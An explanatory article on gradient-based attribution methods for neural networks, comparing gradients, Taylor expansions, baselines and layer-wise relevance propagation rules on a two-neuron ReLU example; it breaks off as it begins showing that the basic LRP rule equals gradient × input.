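# Do gradient-based attribution rules explain a network's layers or the Taylor expansion of its output, and how is their faithfulness tested?

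## Attributions, gradients and Taylor expansions: the basics

Feature attribution is a way of explaining one prediction of a trained model. The model takes a list of numbers, its features (the pixel values of a photograph, say), and returns a number, such as its score for the class "goldfinch". An attribution method gives every feature a score for its part in that number. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, describe the result as a vector of signed contributions. According to the method, features with positive entries pushed the output up and those with negative entries pushed it down. Researchers have computed such scores for networks that process retinal photographs, electrocardiograms and climate simulations.

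Many attribution methods start from the output and pass scores backwards through the network to the inputs. The formula for passing scores from one layer to the layer before it is called a propagation rule. Researchers disagree about what the final input scores describe. Most of the mathematics behind the disagreement can be shown with a network that has two hidden neurons.

### A network small enough to compute by hand

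A neural network consists of layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies the values it receives by numbers called weights, adds up the products, usually adds a constant called the bias, and applies a nonlinear function to the sum. A common choice is the ReLU, or rectified linear unit, $\max(0, z)$, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Training sets the weights and biases, which then stay fixed during attribution.

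The running example has two inputs, two hidden neurons, one output and no biases:

$$h_1 = \text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2), \qquad h_2 = \text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2), \qquad y = 2h_1 + h_2.$$

For the input $x_1 = 2$, $x_2 = 1$, the hidden neurons take the values $h_1 = 1$ and $h_2 = 3$, and the output is $y = 5$. An attribution must account for this output with one score for $x_1$ and one for $x_2$.

The gradient of $y$ lists its partial derivatives, the rates at which $y$ changes when one input changes and the other stays fixed. Software computes it by backpropagation, which applies the chain rule from the output backwards. In the example, $h_1$ reaches the output with weight 2 and $h_2$ with weight 1. Both sums are positive, so both ReLUs have slope 1. $x_1$ enters both neurons with weight 1, so its partial derivative is $2 \cdot 1 + 1 \cdot 1 = 3$. $x_2$ enters $h_1$ with weight $-1$ and $h_2$ with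 weight 1, so its partial derivative is $2 \cdot (-1) + 1 \cdot 1 = -1$. The gradient is $(3, -1)$, so raising $x_1$ by 0.01 raises the output by 0.03, and raising $x_2$ by 0.01 lowers it by 0.01.

The gradient is itself propagated back through the layers, and the chain rule guarantees that the values reaching the inputs are the slopes of $y$ with respect to those inputs. Other propagation rules pass back different quantities, so they need their own arguments for what the values at the inputs mean.

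### Sensitivity and contribution

A derivative measures sensitivity, or how much the output changes when a feature changes slightly. An attribution is supposed to measure contribution, or how much of the output is due to the feature. Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2022), in *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods*, illustrate the difference with the function $\sin(X_1) + \cos(X_2)$ at the point $(0, 0)$, where the output is 1. The derivative is 1 for $X_1$ and 0 for $X_2$, so the output is sensitive only to $X_1$. But $\sin(0) = 0$ and $\cos(0) = 1$, so the whole output comes from the $X_2$ term. The two quantities also have different units. If the output is rainfall in millimetres and the feature is a temperature, sensitivity is in millimetres per degree and contribution is in millimetres, so only contributions can add up to the rainfall.

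For a linear model, sensitivity and contribution are easy to connect. If $y = w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2$, the sensitivity to $x_1$ is $w_1$ and its contribution is $w_1 x_1$, the derivative multiplied by the feature's value. This product is called gradient × input. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) proves that, on a linear model, every attribution method that meets three common axioms returns exactly gradient × input. A nonlinear model adds a remainder, and the arguments about attribution are in effect about that remainder.

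*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) uses a one-neuron example to show how badly a gradient can mislead. The function $f(x) = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x)$ rises from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$ and then stays flat. At $x = 2$ its gradient is 0, although $x$ is the only input and setting it to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0. This is called saturation, and it also occurs in real networks. In *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, Sturmfels and colleagues (2020) faded photographs in from black and recorded the output of Inception V4, an image classifier. The score for the correct class rose early in the fade and then barely changed, so the gradient at the full image reflected little of that rise.

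Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, compared plain gradients with methods that weight the gradient by the input or behave similarly. They used a ReLU network trained to forecast Lorenz-63, a chaotic system of three variables that weather researchers use as a test case. The network forecast the system almost perfectly ($R^2 = 0.9999$), but the signed scores from the two groups of methods were practically uncorrelated, with correlations between −0.08 and 0.02. When the signs were dropped, the correlations reached 0.35. Someone who read this network's gradient map as a map of contributions would therefore get the direction of influence right about as often as by guessing.

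### Baselines

The sine and cosine example credits $X_2$ with the whole output by reading the formula term by term, but a trained network has no such terms to read. The usual solution is to compare the input with a baseline, a reference input that stands for the features being absent. But in that example, an all-zeros baseline is identical to the input, so there is no difference to attribute.

Sarpong and Commey list the common choices: all zeros, the average of the data, random samples from the training data, or something tailored to the material, such as a blurred copy of an image. For the running example the baseline is $(0, 0)$, and the outputs with one or both features at zero are these:

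| Input $(x_1, x_2)$ | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | Output $y$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1), the input to explain | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| (0, 1), with $x_1$ absent | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (2, 0), with $x_2$ absent | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| (0, 0), the baseline | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The output falls to 1 without $x_1$ and rises to 6 without $x_2$. Many methods are designed to satisfy completeness, the property that the attributions sum to the difference between the output at the input and the output at the baseline. Here they would have to sum to 5.

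A baseline of zero is convenient but often wrong. Sturmfels and colleagues imagine a medical model that uses blood sugar as a feature. A patient with a blood sugar of zero would be in mortal danger, but a method that multiplies by the distance from a zero baseline gives the feature a score of zero. In medical imaging, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods*, object that a blank or noisy image is not a plausible scan of the kind the model has been given. Routine data preparation can also change what zero means. In the Lorenz-63 study, the system never visits the raw zero state. After standardisation, zero means the average state, so the scores explain departures from the average.

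### The Taylor expansion

A Taylor expansion replaces a function near a chosen point with a polynomial whose derivatives at that point match the function's own. For two variables, around the point $(a, b)$ and up to second order, it reads

$$f(x_1, x_2) \approx f(a,b) + f_1\,(x_1 - a) + f_2\,(x_2 - b) + \tfrac{1}{2} f_{11}\,(x_1 - a)^2 + f_{12}\,(x_1 - a)(x_2 - b) + \tfrac{1}{2} f_{22}\,(x_2 - b)^2.$$

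The subscripts mark partial derivatives at $(a, b)$, so $f_1$ is the slope in $x_1$, $f_{11}$ is how fast that slope changes with $x_1$, and $f_{12}$ is how fast it changes with $x_2$. The mixed term has no factor of one half because it combines two equal mixed derivatives, as LibreTexts' *Taylor Polynomials of Functions of Two Variables* explains.

Apart from the constant, every term involves a single feature except $f_{12}\,(x_1 - a)(x_2 - b)$, which is zero when either feature equals its reference value. A feature's independent effect is the sum of all terms that involve only that feature. The interaction effect of a set of two or more features is the sum of all terms that involve exactly the features in that set. *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (Deng, Zou and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a model that recognises a study room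 by the formula $3\,x_{\text{book}} + 2\,x_{\text{desk}}\,x_{\text{lamp}}\,x_{\text{book}}$, where each variable is 1 if the object is in the picture and 0 if it is not. The book has an independent effect of 3. The interaction effect of 2 is present only when all three objects are in the picture, and the polynomial does not determine how to divide it among them.

An expansion also depends on the point around which it is made. Calculus notes from the University of Texas give the example of $\sin x \sin y$. Near $(0, 0)$, its second-order expansion is $xy$, which consists only of an interaction term. Near $(\pi/2, \pi/2)$, it is $1 - \tfrac{1}{2}(x - \pi/2)^2 - \tfrac{1}{2}(y - \pi/2)^2$, which has no interaction term. Whether two features "interact" at second order therefore depends on both the function and the chosen point.

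This matters for attribution because the baseline often serves as the point of expansion. An example from Sarpong and Commey is $f = x_1 x_2$ at the input $(1, 1)$. Around $(0, 0)$, the expansion has only the mixed term $x_1 x_2$, which equals 1 at the input, and symmetry suggests giving each feature half the credit. Around $(1, 0)$, the expansion is $x_2 + (x_1 - 1)\,x_2$. At the input, the first term is 1 and the mixed term is 0, so $x_2$ gets all the credit, even though the model and the prediction are unchanged.

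The expansion can also be taken around the input instead of the baseline. Deng and colleagues expand around the baseline and evaluate at the input, whereas Higgs and colleagues derive gradient × input by taking the slopes at the input and extrapolating back to zero. The products of slope and feature value then add up to an estimate of how much the output changes between the all-zero input and the actual one. Both are Taylor expansions of the output, but they give different results on a curved function. The claim that a method is a Taylor expansion is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the function and the point around which it is expanded.

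### Linear regions

ReLU networks complicate matters further because their output has kinks but no curvature. For any given input, each neuron is either on, and passes its sum along unchanged, or off, and outputs zero. As long as no neuron switches, every layer only multiplies and adds, so the whole network reduces to a single formula of the form "weights times inputs plus a constant". Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025) write out this reduction layer by layer in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*. They also found six non-equivalent definitions of "linear region" in the literature, some based on which neurons are on and others only on the function the network computes. Here, a linear region is a connected set of inputs on which the network's gradient is constant.

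In the running example both neurons are on when $x_1 - x_2 > 0$ and $x_1 + x_2 > 0$. Each condition cuts the plane in half, and the wedge where the halves overlap contains the input $(2, 1)$. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (2018) gives the general version, in which the region around an input is the intersection of one half-space per hidden neuron. Inside the wedge the network is simply

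$$y = 2(x_1 - x_2) + (x_1 + x_2) = 3x_1 - x_2.$$

A first-order expansion around $(2, 1)$ is exact throughout this wedge. All second derivatives are zero there, so the expansion contains no interaction between $x_1$ and $x_2$.

The formula can fail outside the wedge. The point $(2, 0)$ is still inside, and the formula gives the correct output of 6. At $(0, 1)$, which is outside, the formula gives $-1$ but the network returns 1, because setting $x_1$ to 0 switches $h_1$ off and the network then computes $x_1 + x_2$. The two features affect each other's influence on the output, but only through the switching of neurons, which derivatives at $(2, 1)$ cannot capture.

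The all-zero baseline is an even worse point to expand around. Four linear regions meet at $(0, 0)$, with the formulas $3x_1 - x_2$, $x_1 + x_2$, $2x_1 - 2x_2$ and $0$, so the network has no gradient there and its Taylor expansion around the baseline does not exist. Deng and colleagues acknowledge the problem in a footnote and instead use softplus, a smooth approximation of the ReLU, to gain insight into ReLU networks. This is reasonable, but the expansion then describes a similar network with softplus in place of ReLU.

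How far an expansion holds depends on how finely the regions divide the space. A network with $s$ hidden neurons has at most $2^s$ on/off patterns, which is a very large number even for small networks. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) reports that randomly initialised deep networks have, on average, far fewer regions than the theoretical maximum. Still, replacing a feature with zero is a large step, and in the two-neuron example half of such steps cross a boundary.

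### What a score passed backwards might describe

Different networks can compute the same function, so a score passed back through the layers may reflect the backward pass through one particular network rather than the output as a function of the inputs. Suppose someone replaces $h_1$ in the running example with two identical copies, each with output weight 1 instead of the single weight of 2. The output stays the same for every input, and so does the gradient. A method has implementation invariance if any two networks that compute the same function receive the same attributions. A propagation rule uses the values and weights inside the layers, so it isn't guaranteed to have this property.

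Four views compete:

- Relevance rules, which pass shares of the output itself from layer to layer, are Taylor expansions made one layer at a time.
- The rules are gradients of the whole network in another form, a modified gradient multiplied by the input.
- Every attribution method shares out the Taylor terms of the output, and methods differ only in the shares, a result that Deng and colleagues prove for fourteen of them.
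- Some rules trace the propagation and lose the decision, so that their scores look like an explanation but reflect the input and the wiring more than the output in question.

Deciding between them takes more than algebra, because a rule with a tidy derivation can still describe the model poorly. They also have to be judged on faithfulness, the extent to which an attribution reflects what the model does, whether or not it looks sensible to people. Mamalakis and colleagues point out that an explanation may make perfect physical sense without being the strategy the network uses. The reverse also happens. In the Lorenz-63 study, the network's sensitivities could depart most from the true physics where it forecast best. A gradient that shows such a departure is faithful to the network even though it looks wrong to a physicist.

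Faithfulness also differs from fitting error, which measures how closely a derived Taylor formula reproduces the scores a method returns. Ancona and colleagues (2017) prove a limit on faithfulness in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*. Unless the model behaves linearly, none of the methods they compare can match the change in output for every possible set of removed features, because one score per feature can't fully represent interactions. In the running example, no pair of scores for $x_1$ and $x_2$ can reproduce the output changes for all three removals in the table above.

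## The view that relevance rules are Taylor expansions made layer by layer

The best-known family of relevance rules is layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP. *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) introduced it to show which pixels led an image classifier to its decision. LRP first sets the output neuron's relevance to the class score. Each neuron then splits its relevance among the neurons that feed it, and each of those adds up the shares it receives, until the relevance reaches the pixels.

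### Splitting the relevance

Bach and colleagues define LRP by a constraint, which they call conservation. The total relevance has to stay the same from layer to layer:

$$f(x) = \dots = \sum_j R_j = \sum_i R_i = \dots = \sum_p R_p$$

Here $j$ runs over the neurons of one layer, $i$ over those of the layer below, and $p$ over the pixels. The tutorial *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (Montavon, Samek and Müller, 2017) compares relevance to the current in an electrical circuit, where whatever flows into a node must flow out.

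Conservation rules out very little. A map that gives every pixel an equal part of the output conserves relevance, and so does a map that gives the whole output to the first pixel, as Montavon, Bach and colleagues (2015) point out in *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition*. LRP therefore needs a rule for the shares. The basic rule makes them proportional to activation times weight:

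$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{x_i w_{ij}}{z_j}\,R_j, \qquad z_j = \sum_i x_i w_{ij} + b_j$$

$R_{i \leftarrow j}$ is the share of relevance that neuron $j$ passes down to neuron $i$, $x_i$ is the value of neuron $i$, $w_{ij}$ is the weight between them and $b_j$ is the bias. If neuron $i$ supplied 40% of the sum $z_j$, it gets 40% of neuron $j$'s relevance. If its contribution has the opposite sign to $z_j$, its share has the opposite sign to neuron $j$'s relevance.

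In the running example, the output of 5 is the sum of $2 \cdot 1$ from $h_1$ and $1 \cdot 3$ from $h_2$, so the hidden relevances are 2 and 3. The sum inside $h_1$ is $2 - 1 = 1$, so its relevance of 2 splits into $4$ for $x_1$ and $-2$ for $x_2$. The sum inside $h_2$ is $2 + 1 = 3$, so its relevance of 3 splits into $2$ for $x_1$ and $1$ for $x_2$. The totals are $6$ for $x_1$ and $-1$ for $x_2$, the same as their gradient × input scores. The rival gradient view builds on this agreement.

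The basic rule has two problems. The shares of a neuron's relevance add up to $R_j(1 - b_j/z_j)$, so a positive bias absorbs some of the relevance of an active neuron. The more serious problem is that small denominators can make the shares very large. If a neuron receives contributions of 5 and −4.99, their sum is 0.01, and one unit of relevance becomes shares of 500 and −499. Bach and colleagues offer two remedies.

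The ε rule pushes the denominator away from zero by a chosen amount $\varepsilon$:

$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{x_i w_{ij}}{z_j + \varepsilon\,\text{sign}(z_j)}\,R_j$$

With $\varepsilon = 1$ in the lower layer of the example, $h_1$ passes on 1 of its 2 units and $h_2$ passes on 2.25 of its 3. The scores shrink to 3.5 and −0.25, and the remaining 1.75 units disappear. The ε rule trades some conservation for stability, and it most strongly dampens neurons whose inputs nearly cancel.

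The αβ rule handles the positive and negative contributions separately:

$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \left(\alpha\,\frac{(x_i w_{ij})^+}{\sum_{i'} (x_{i'} w_{i'j})^+} - \beta\,\frac{(x_i w_{ij})^-}{\sum_{i'} (x_{i'} w_{i'j})^-}\right) R_j, \qquad \alpha - \beta = 1$$

The superscripts keep only the positive or only the negative part. (Bach and colleagues write a plus sign in front of $\beta$ and require $\alpha + \beta = 1$, so their $\beta = -1$ is the $\beta = 1$ of later papers.) With $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = 1$, a neuron passes twice its relevance to the inputs that excited it and subtracts an amount equal to its relevance from the inputs that inhibited it. This conserves relevance only if the neuron has inputs of both kinds. The neuron $h_2$ has no inhibiting input, so its second fraction is 0/0. If software sets this fraction to zero, $h_2$ passes back 6 units of relevance instead of 3.

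None of this explains why shares should be proportional to activation times weight. Bach and colleagues call their rules heuristic and leave the question open. They also say that LRP differs from a Taylor series because it requires no second point besides the input. Five of the six researchers later proposed deep Taylor decomposition, a justification that does use a second point.

### Why not expand the whole output

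The obvious way to get scores from a Taylor expansion is to expand the network's output around a root point $\tilde{x}$, an input at which the output is zero:

$$f(x) = \sum_p \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_p}\bigg|_{\tilde{x}} (x_p - \tilde{x}_p) + \text{higher-order terms}$$

Each term in the sum belongs to one pixel and can serve as that pixel's score. Montavon and colleagues illustrate a good root point with a photograph of a building. The root point is the same photograph with the building blurred and the trees and sky unchanged, so the two images differ only in the building.

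Real classifiers rarely have such a root. A change to the image that nobody would notice can drastically change their output, so Bach and colleagues warn that a search for a nearby root may end at an image that looks the same as the original, which makes the difference between the two uninformative. Searching along the straight line to the nearest example of another class avoids this problem, but the line is likely to pass through images that don't look like photographs. The search is also slow, because it has to evaluate the network repeatedly, and it may fail, because the minimisation is not convex in general. In their 2019 overview, *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, Montavon, Binder and colleagues add that a network's gradient is noisy even where its output is accurate.

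The two-neuron network shows the difficulty. Its output is zero only where both hidden neurons are off, and the point in that region nearest to $(2, 1)$ is $(0, 0)$, where the network has no gradient. In their tutorial, Montavon and colleagues avoid this problem for ReLU networks without biases by approaching zero along the straight line from the input. That line stays inside the input's linear region, so the gradient along it is the same as at the input, and the scores are again gradient × input.

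Gradient × input scores can jump between nearly identical inputs. The tutorial's example is a small ReLU network that computes $\max(x_1, x_2)$ for positive inputs. At $(1.01, 1)$, gradient × input gives all the credit to $x_1$, with scores of 1.01 and 0. At $(1, 1.01)$, it gives all the credit to $x_2$, although the input has barely changed and the output is the same. Deep Taylor decomposition gives 0.51 and 0.5 at the first point and 0.5 and 0.51 at the second. Its proponents cite this continuity as a main reason to prefer it, since nearly identical inputs with nearly identical outputs should have nearly identical explanations.

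### Expanding one neuron at a time

Deep Taylor decomposition replaces the one large expansion with a small expansion for every neuron. It assumes that a neuron's relevance is its activation times a positive constant $c_j$:

$$R_j = c_j \max\Big(0, \sum_i x_i w_{ij} + b_j\Big)$$

This is another ReLU neuron with rescaled weights when treated as a function of the layer below, and its roots are easy to find. The derivation for an active neuron follows.

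1. Choose a search direction with components $v_i$ and move from the actual values $x_i$ to $\tilde{x}_i = x_i - t\,v_i$.
2. Stop where the neuron's sum reaches zero, which happens at $t = (\sum_i x_i w_{ij} + b_j) / \sum_i v_i w_{ij}$. The point $\tilde{x}$ is the root point for this neuron.
3. Between the root and the actual values the neuron is on, so its relevance is linear with slope $c_j w_{ij}$. The expansion has no higher-order terms, and $R_j = \sum_i c_j w_{ij}(x_i - \tilde{x}_i)$.
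4. Replace $x_i - \tilde{x}_i$ with $t\,v_i$ and simplify. The term for input $i$ becomes

$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{v_i w_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} v_{i'} w_{i'j}}\,R_j$$

The constant $c_j$ has dropped out, so we don't need to know its value. We don't need to compute the root either, because the direction alone determines the shares. The shares add up to $R_j$ whatever the bias. The ReLU has a kink at the root, where the derivation uses the slope on the active side by convention.

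In the running example, the first expansion is of the output, $y = 2h_1 + h_2$. Hidden activations cannot be negative, so the only root is $h_1 = h_2 = 0$. Expanding around it gives the terms $2 \cdot 1 = 2$ and $1 \cdot 3 = 3$, which are the hidden relevances found before. As functions of the inputs, these relevances are $2\,\text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$ and $\text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2)$. Each is a constant, 2 or 1, times a ReLU activation, so the assumption holds exactly in this network.

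The z⁺ rule then searches for a root by shrinking only the inputs with positive weights. For $h_1$, this means lowering $x_1$ and leaving $x_2$ at 1, so $x_1 - x_2$ reaches zero at the root $(1, 1)$. Since $x_1$ has moved by 1 at a slope of 2 and $x_2$ has not moved, $h_1$ passes 2 units of relevance to $x_1$ and none to $x_2$. Both weights of $h_2$ are positive, so both inputs shrink together to the root $(0, 0)$. They move by 2 and 1 at a slope of 1, which gives shares of 2 and 1. The input relevances are $(4, 1)$, which add up to the output of 5.

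### Search directions and the rules they give

Other directions give other rules, such as the γ rule from the 2019 overview. It multiplies the positive weights by $1 + \gamma$ before computing the shares, where $\gamma$ is a positive number the user chooses. *Always Keep Your Promises* (Lee and Millan Arias, 2025) describes the rule as boosting positive contributions and removing noise from the scores. The table applies four rules to the lower layer of the running example, with hidden relevances of 2 and 3 in every row.

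| Rule | Search direction $v_i$ | Root for $h_1$ | Root for $h_2$ | Scores for $x_1$, $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $x_i$ | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 6, −1 |
| γ, with $\gamma = 1$ | $x_i$, doubled where $w_{ij} > 0$ | (0.67, 0.67) | (0, 0) | 4.67, 0.33 |
| z⁺ | $x_i$ where $w_{ij} > 0$, otherwise 0 | (1, 1) | (0, 0) | 4, 1 |
| w² | $w_{ij}$ | (1.5, 1.5) | (0.5, −0.5) | 2.5, 2.5 |

The z⁺ rule gives input $i$ a share $x_i w_{ij}^+ / \sum_{i'} x_{i'} w_{i'j}^+$ of neuron $j$'s relevance, which is the αβ rule with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$. Under the w² rule, the share is $w_{ij}^2 / \sum_{i'} w_{i'j}^2$. The γ rule equals the basic rule at $\gamma = 0$ and approaches the z⁺ rule as $\gamma$ grows.

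Every row adds up to 5 and comes from an exact expansion of the same two neurons, but the score of $x_2$ ranges from −1 to 2.5. Almost any way of splitting a neuron's relevance corresponds to some search direction, so the derivation justifies a rule only if there is an independent reason to choose that rule's search direction.

Montavon and colleagues look for that reason in the values the inputs can take. If the inputs can be any real number, the natural choice is the nearest root, which is reached by moving from the input along the weight vector. This gives the w² rule. For $h_2$, the nearest root is $(0.5, -0.5)$. The network could not reach this point if $x_1$ and $x_2$ were outputs of an earlier ReLU layer, because $x_2$ could not be negative. The z⁺ search keeps such inputs non-negative because it only shrinks positive values towards zero. It also always finds a root if the bias is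 zero or negative, because once the inputs with positive weights reach zero, the remaining terms cannot activate the neuron.

Pixels need a rule of their own because they have an upper as well as a lower limit. For a pixel between $l_i$ and $h_i$, with $l_i \le 0 \le h_i$, the search runs towards the image that would switch the neuron off most firmly, with the lowest value wherever the weight is positive and the highest wherever it is negative. Montavon and colleagues call the result the z^B rule:

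$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{d_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} d_{i'j}}\,R_j, \qquad d_{ij} = (x_i - l_i)\,w_{ij}^+ + (x_i - h_i)\,w_{ij}^-$$

Unlike the z⁺ rule, it can assign relevance to a pixel whose value is zero. For example, if a neuron responds to darkness at some spot, a black pixel there can receive relevance.

For networks with one hidden layer and no positive biases, Montavon and colleagues prove that the w², z⁺ and z^B rules conserve relevance and never produce a negative score. They count the second property as a virtue because an image without the object then gets an empty map instead of positive and negative scores that cancel. They note that this assumes no pixel is evidence against the object. The running example violates this assumption, since removing $x_2$ raises the output from 5 to 6, yet the z⁺ rule gives $x_2$ a score of +1. The rule treats the inhibition of $h_1$ by $x_2$ as part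 of the background and leaves it out of the scores.

### From one hidden layer to many

In a deeper network the relevance of a hidden neuron is itself the result of a propagation, and nothing guarantees that it still has the form of an activation times a constant. The case for deep Taylor decomposition depends on this step. After one application of the z⁺ rule, the relevance of neuron $j$ in the layer below is

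$$R_j = a_j c_j, \qquad c_j = \sum_k \frac{w_{jk}^+}{\sum_{j'} a_{j'} w_{j'k}^+}\,R_k$$

where $a_j$ is the activation of neuron $j$ and $k$ runs over the neurons above it. The factor $c_j$ cannot be negative. It is not strictly constant, because $a_j$ occurs in the denominator and also influences $R_k$. In the tutorial, Montavon and colleagues argue that it is approximately constant, since the influence of a single activation passes through two nested sums that dilute it. If so, neuron $j$ can have its own expansion, and the procedure repeats down to the input.

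The accuracy of the approximation depends on inhibition. If the neurons above have no biases and only positive weights, $R_k$ is proportional to the denominator, so the two cancel and $c_j$ is exactly constant as long as the constants further up are. If instead the only neuron above computes $\text{ReLU}(a_1 - a_2)$, the factor for $a_1$ is $(a_1 - a_2)/a_1$, up to a constant. With $a_2 = 1$, it is 0.75 at $a_1 = 4$ and 0.875 at $a_1 = 8$. The tutorial is concerned with layers of hundreds of neurons, where each activation matters less. Sixt and Landgraf (2022), in *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition*, dispute both the assumption that $c_j$ is roughly constant and the root points that go with it.

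Montavon and colleagues also trained a small auxiliary network to predict a neuron's relevance from the layer below, and expanded that network instead of assuming the constant. They call this the min-max relevance model, and the version with assumed constants the training-free model. Training an auxiliary model for every neuron of a large network would be impractical, so later work relies on the training-free version, which takes little computation. The tutorial implements the z⁺ rule for a layer in four operations: a forward pass with the negative weights and the biases set to zero, a division of the relevances by the result, a backward pass, and a multiplication by the activations.

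### What the original experiments showed

Bach and colleagues tested LRP before the Taylor derivation existed. One of their networks had three hidden layers of 1,296 units and recognised MNIST's handwritten digits with 99.2% accuracy. LRP's maps for the digit 4 put strong positive relevance on the empty space at the top, where a stroke would have turned the 4 into a 9. To check such maps, they inverted pixels and measured the network's prediction, which fell quickly when they started with the highest-scoring pixels and much more slowly when they started with those scoring closest to zero. This was evidence that the basic rule finds pixels that matter to the network, including pixels outside the digit that a person might have overlooked. They also applied LRP to a ready-made network for ImageNet's 1,000 object classes. The map for a tabby cat highlighted the cat's fur, but also the road surface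 underneath, which had a similar colour and texture.

The first experiments with deep Taylor decomposition also used MNIST. Montavon and colleagues placed two digits side by side and trained a network with 400 hidden neurons to output 100 if one of them was a 0, 1, 2 or 3, and 0 otherwise. They kept all biases at or below zero, as the theory requires. They compared their rules with squared gradients and with an expansion of the whole output around a nearby point where the output had fallen below a tenth of its value. The whole-output expansion lost a large fraction of the relevance, while the w² and z^B rules conserved all of it. On a network with two such layers, the training-free version of deep Taylor decomposition again conserved all of the relevance and the trained version nearly all of it, whereas squared gradients and the whole-output expansion produced noisy and incomplete maps.

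For the one-layer network, the conservation result confirms what the proofs already guaranteed, but it does not test whether the scores went to the right pixels. Montavon and colleagues judged that mostly by looking at the maps, as they did for two large ImageNet networks, CaffeNet and GoogLeNet. For these two networks, they used the z^B rule in the first layer and the z⁺ rule in all the others. They also had to adapt the method to the networks' positive biases, which they treated as extra neurons that can receive relevance. The relevance maps covered whole objects, such as both frogs in a picture of two, while the squared gradients concentrated on a few pixels.

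In their supplement, Montavon and colleagues compare deep Taylor maps with maps from the older αβ and ε rules. The deep Taylor maps looked similar on every network, whereas the best settings for the older rules changed from one network to the next. With $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = 1$, for example, the maps were good on CaffeNet but too sparse on GoogLeNet. Although the deep Taylor rules have the cleaner derivation, the older rules gave sharper maps and put less relevance on irrelevant parts of the image. They could not explain why.

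The tutorial adds a removal test on a convolutional network, whose early layers scan the image in small patches. When Montavon and colleagues blacked out 4 × 4 patches in order of relevance, the score dropped faster for deep Taylor decomposition than for squared gradients or gradient × input. They present this as a single case and warn that the result depends partly on the removal method.

Taylor expansions were also useful for layers that the original rules did not cover. Some image networks contain normalisation layers, which divide each activation by a quantity computed from its neighbours, and early users of LRP skipped these layers during the backward pass. *Layer-wise Relevance Propagation for Neural Networks with Local Renormalization Layers* (2016) derives a rule for them from a first-order expansion, and the extended method clearly outperformed the original LRP on three datasets.

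### Mixing rules by layer

Few people now apply one rule to a whole network. The tutorial's default already mixes rules, using the z⁺ rule in the hidden layers and, in the first layer, the z^B rule for pixels or the w² rule for unbounded inputs. If the maps are too diffuse or the user needs negative scores, the tutorial recommends switching the hidden layers to the αβ rule with $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = 1$. It also recommends designing the network with no positive biases and few fully connected layers, because LRP spreads relevance too thinly when every neuron receives input from every neuron in the layer below.

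Later mixtures choose the rule for each layer by its depth and type. Nyiri and Gibaru (2025) summarise the reasoning for images in *Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*. Scores in the lower layers should be smooth because these layers are close to the map that people will look at, and the γ rule smooths the scores by favouring positive evidence. In the higher layers, the ε rule absorbs relevance where contributions are weak or contradict each other. *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods*, a study of tissue images, similarly uses the ε rule with $\varepsilon = 1$ in the fully connected classification layer and the αβ rule in the convolutional layers below it.

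Another reason to keep a signed rule near the output is that the z⁺ rule discards negative weights, which often distinguish one class from another. If the z⁺ rule is used in every layer, the maps for "cat" and "dog" in the same picture can look much alike. Researchers had been choosing rules by layer based on how the maps looked, until Kohlbrenner, Bauer and colleagues (2019) measured the effect. They found that mixing rules located objects and separated classes better than using one rule throughout. Their version, as Sixt and Landgraf describe it, uses the basic rule in the fully connected layers and the z⁺ rule in the convolutional ones.

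The Taylor view is compatible with such mixtures of rules, since changing the rule from layer to layer just means choosing different root points. But the basic rule near the output can give some neurons negative relevance, which conflicts with the assumption of a positive constant. The algebra of the single expansion still works with a negative constant, but the scores are no longer guaranteed to be positive.

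The theory does not provide a way to choose among the rules. The permitted range of the inputs narrows the options but still leaves more than one. The reasons given for later mixtures of rules concern smoothness, noise and the separation of classes, none of which appears in the derivation. According to Sixt and Landgraf, the 2019 overview ultimately advises users "to ask the human what kind of explanation is most understandable". Nyiri and Gibaru complain that users have to tune the settings and mix the rules anew for each dataset, and they propose a rule that has no settings but gives up exact conservation.

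The Taylor justification is nevertheless still used. Lee and Millan Arias derive the ε rule from an expansion around zero, assuming that a neuron's relevance is proportional to its value. They also choose rules for elementary operations, such as additions and matrix products, rather than for whole layers. Their software has rules for 47 operations, including those that make up the attention layers of language models, and could process 99.92% of the steps in 15 different networks.

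## The view that the rules are gradients of the whole network in another form

In the running example, the basic LRP rule and gradient × input both gave the scores $(6, -1)$. *Not Just a Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) showed that the two agree in every ReLU network, and *Investigating the influence of noise and distractors* (Kindermans, Müller and colleagues, 2016) gave a second proof later that year. In these networks, the basic rule therefore computes the gradient indirectly, although it looks like a way of dividing up the output.

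### From relevance to gradient, one layer at a time

The proof assumes ReLU neurons, the basic rule with each neuron's bias in the denominator, and an $\varepsilon$ small enough to ignore. Let $z_j$ be the sum inside neuron $j$ and $a_j$ its value after the ReLU. The claim is that every neuron's relevance equals its activation times the derivative of the output with respect to that activation:

$$R_j = a_j\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial a_j}$$

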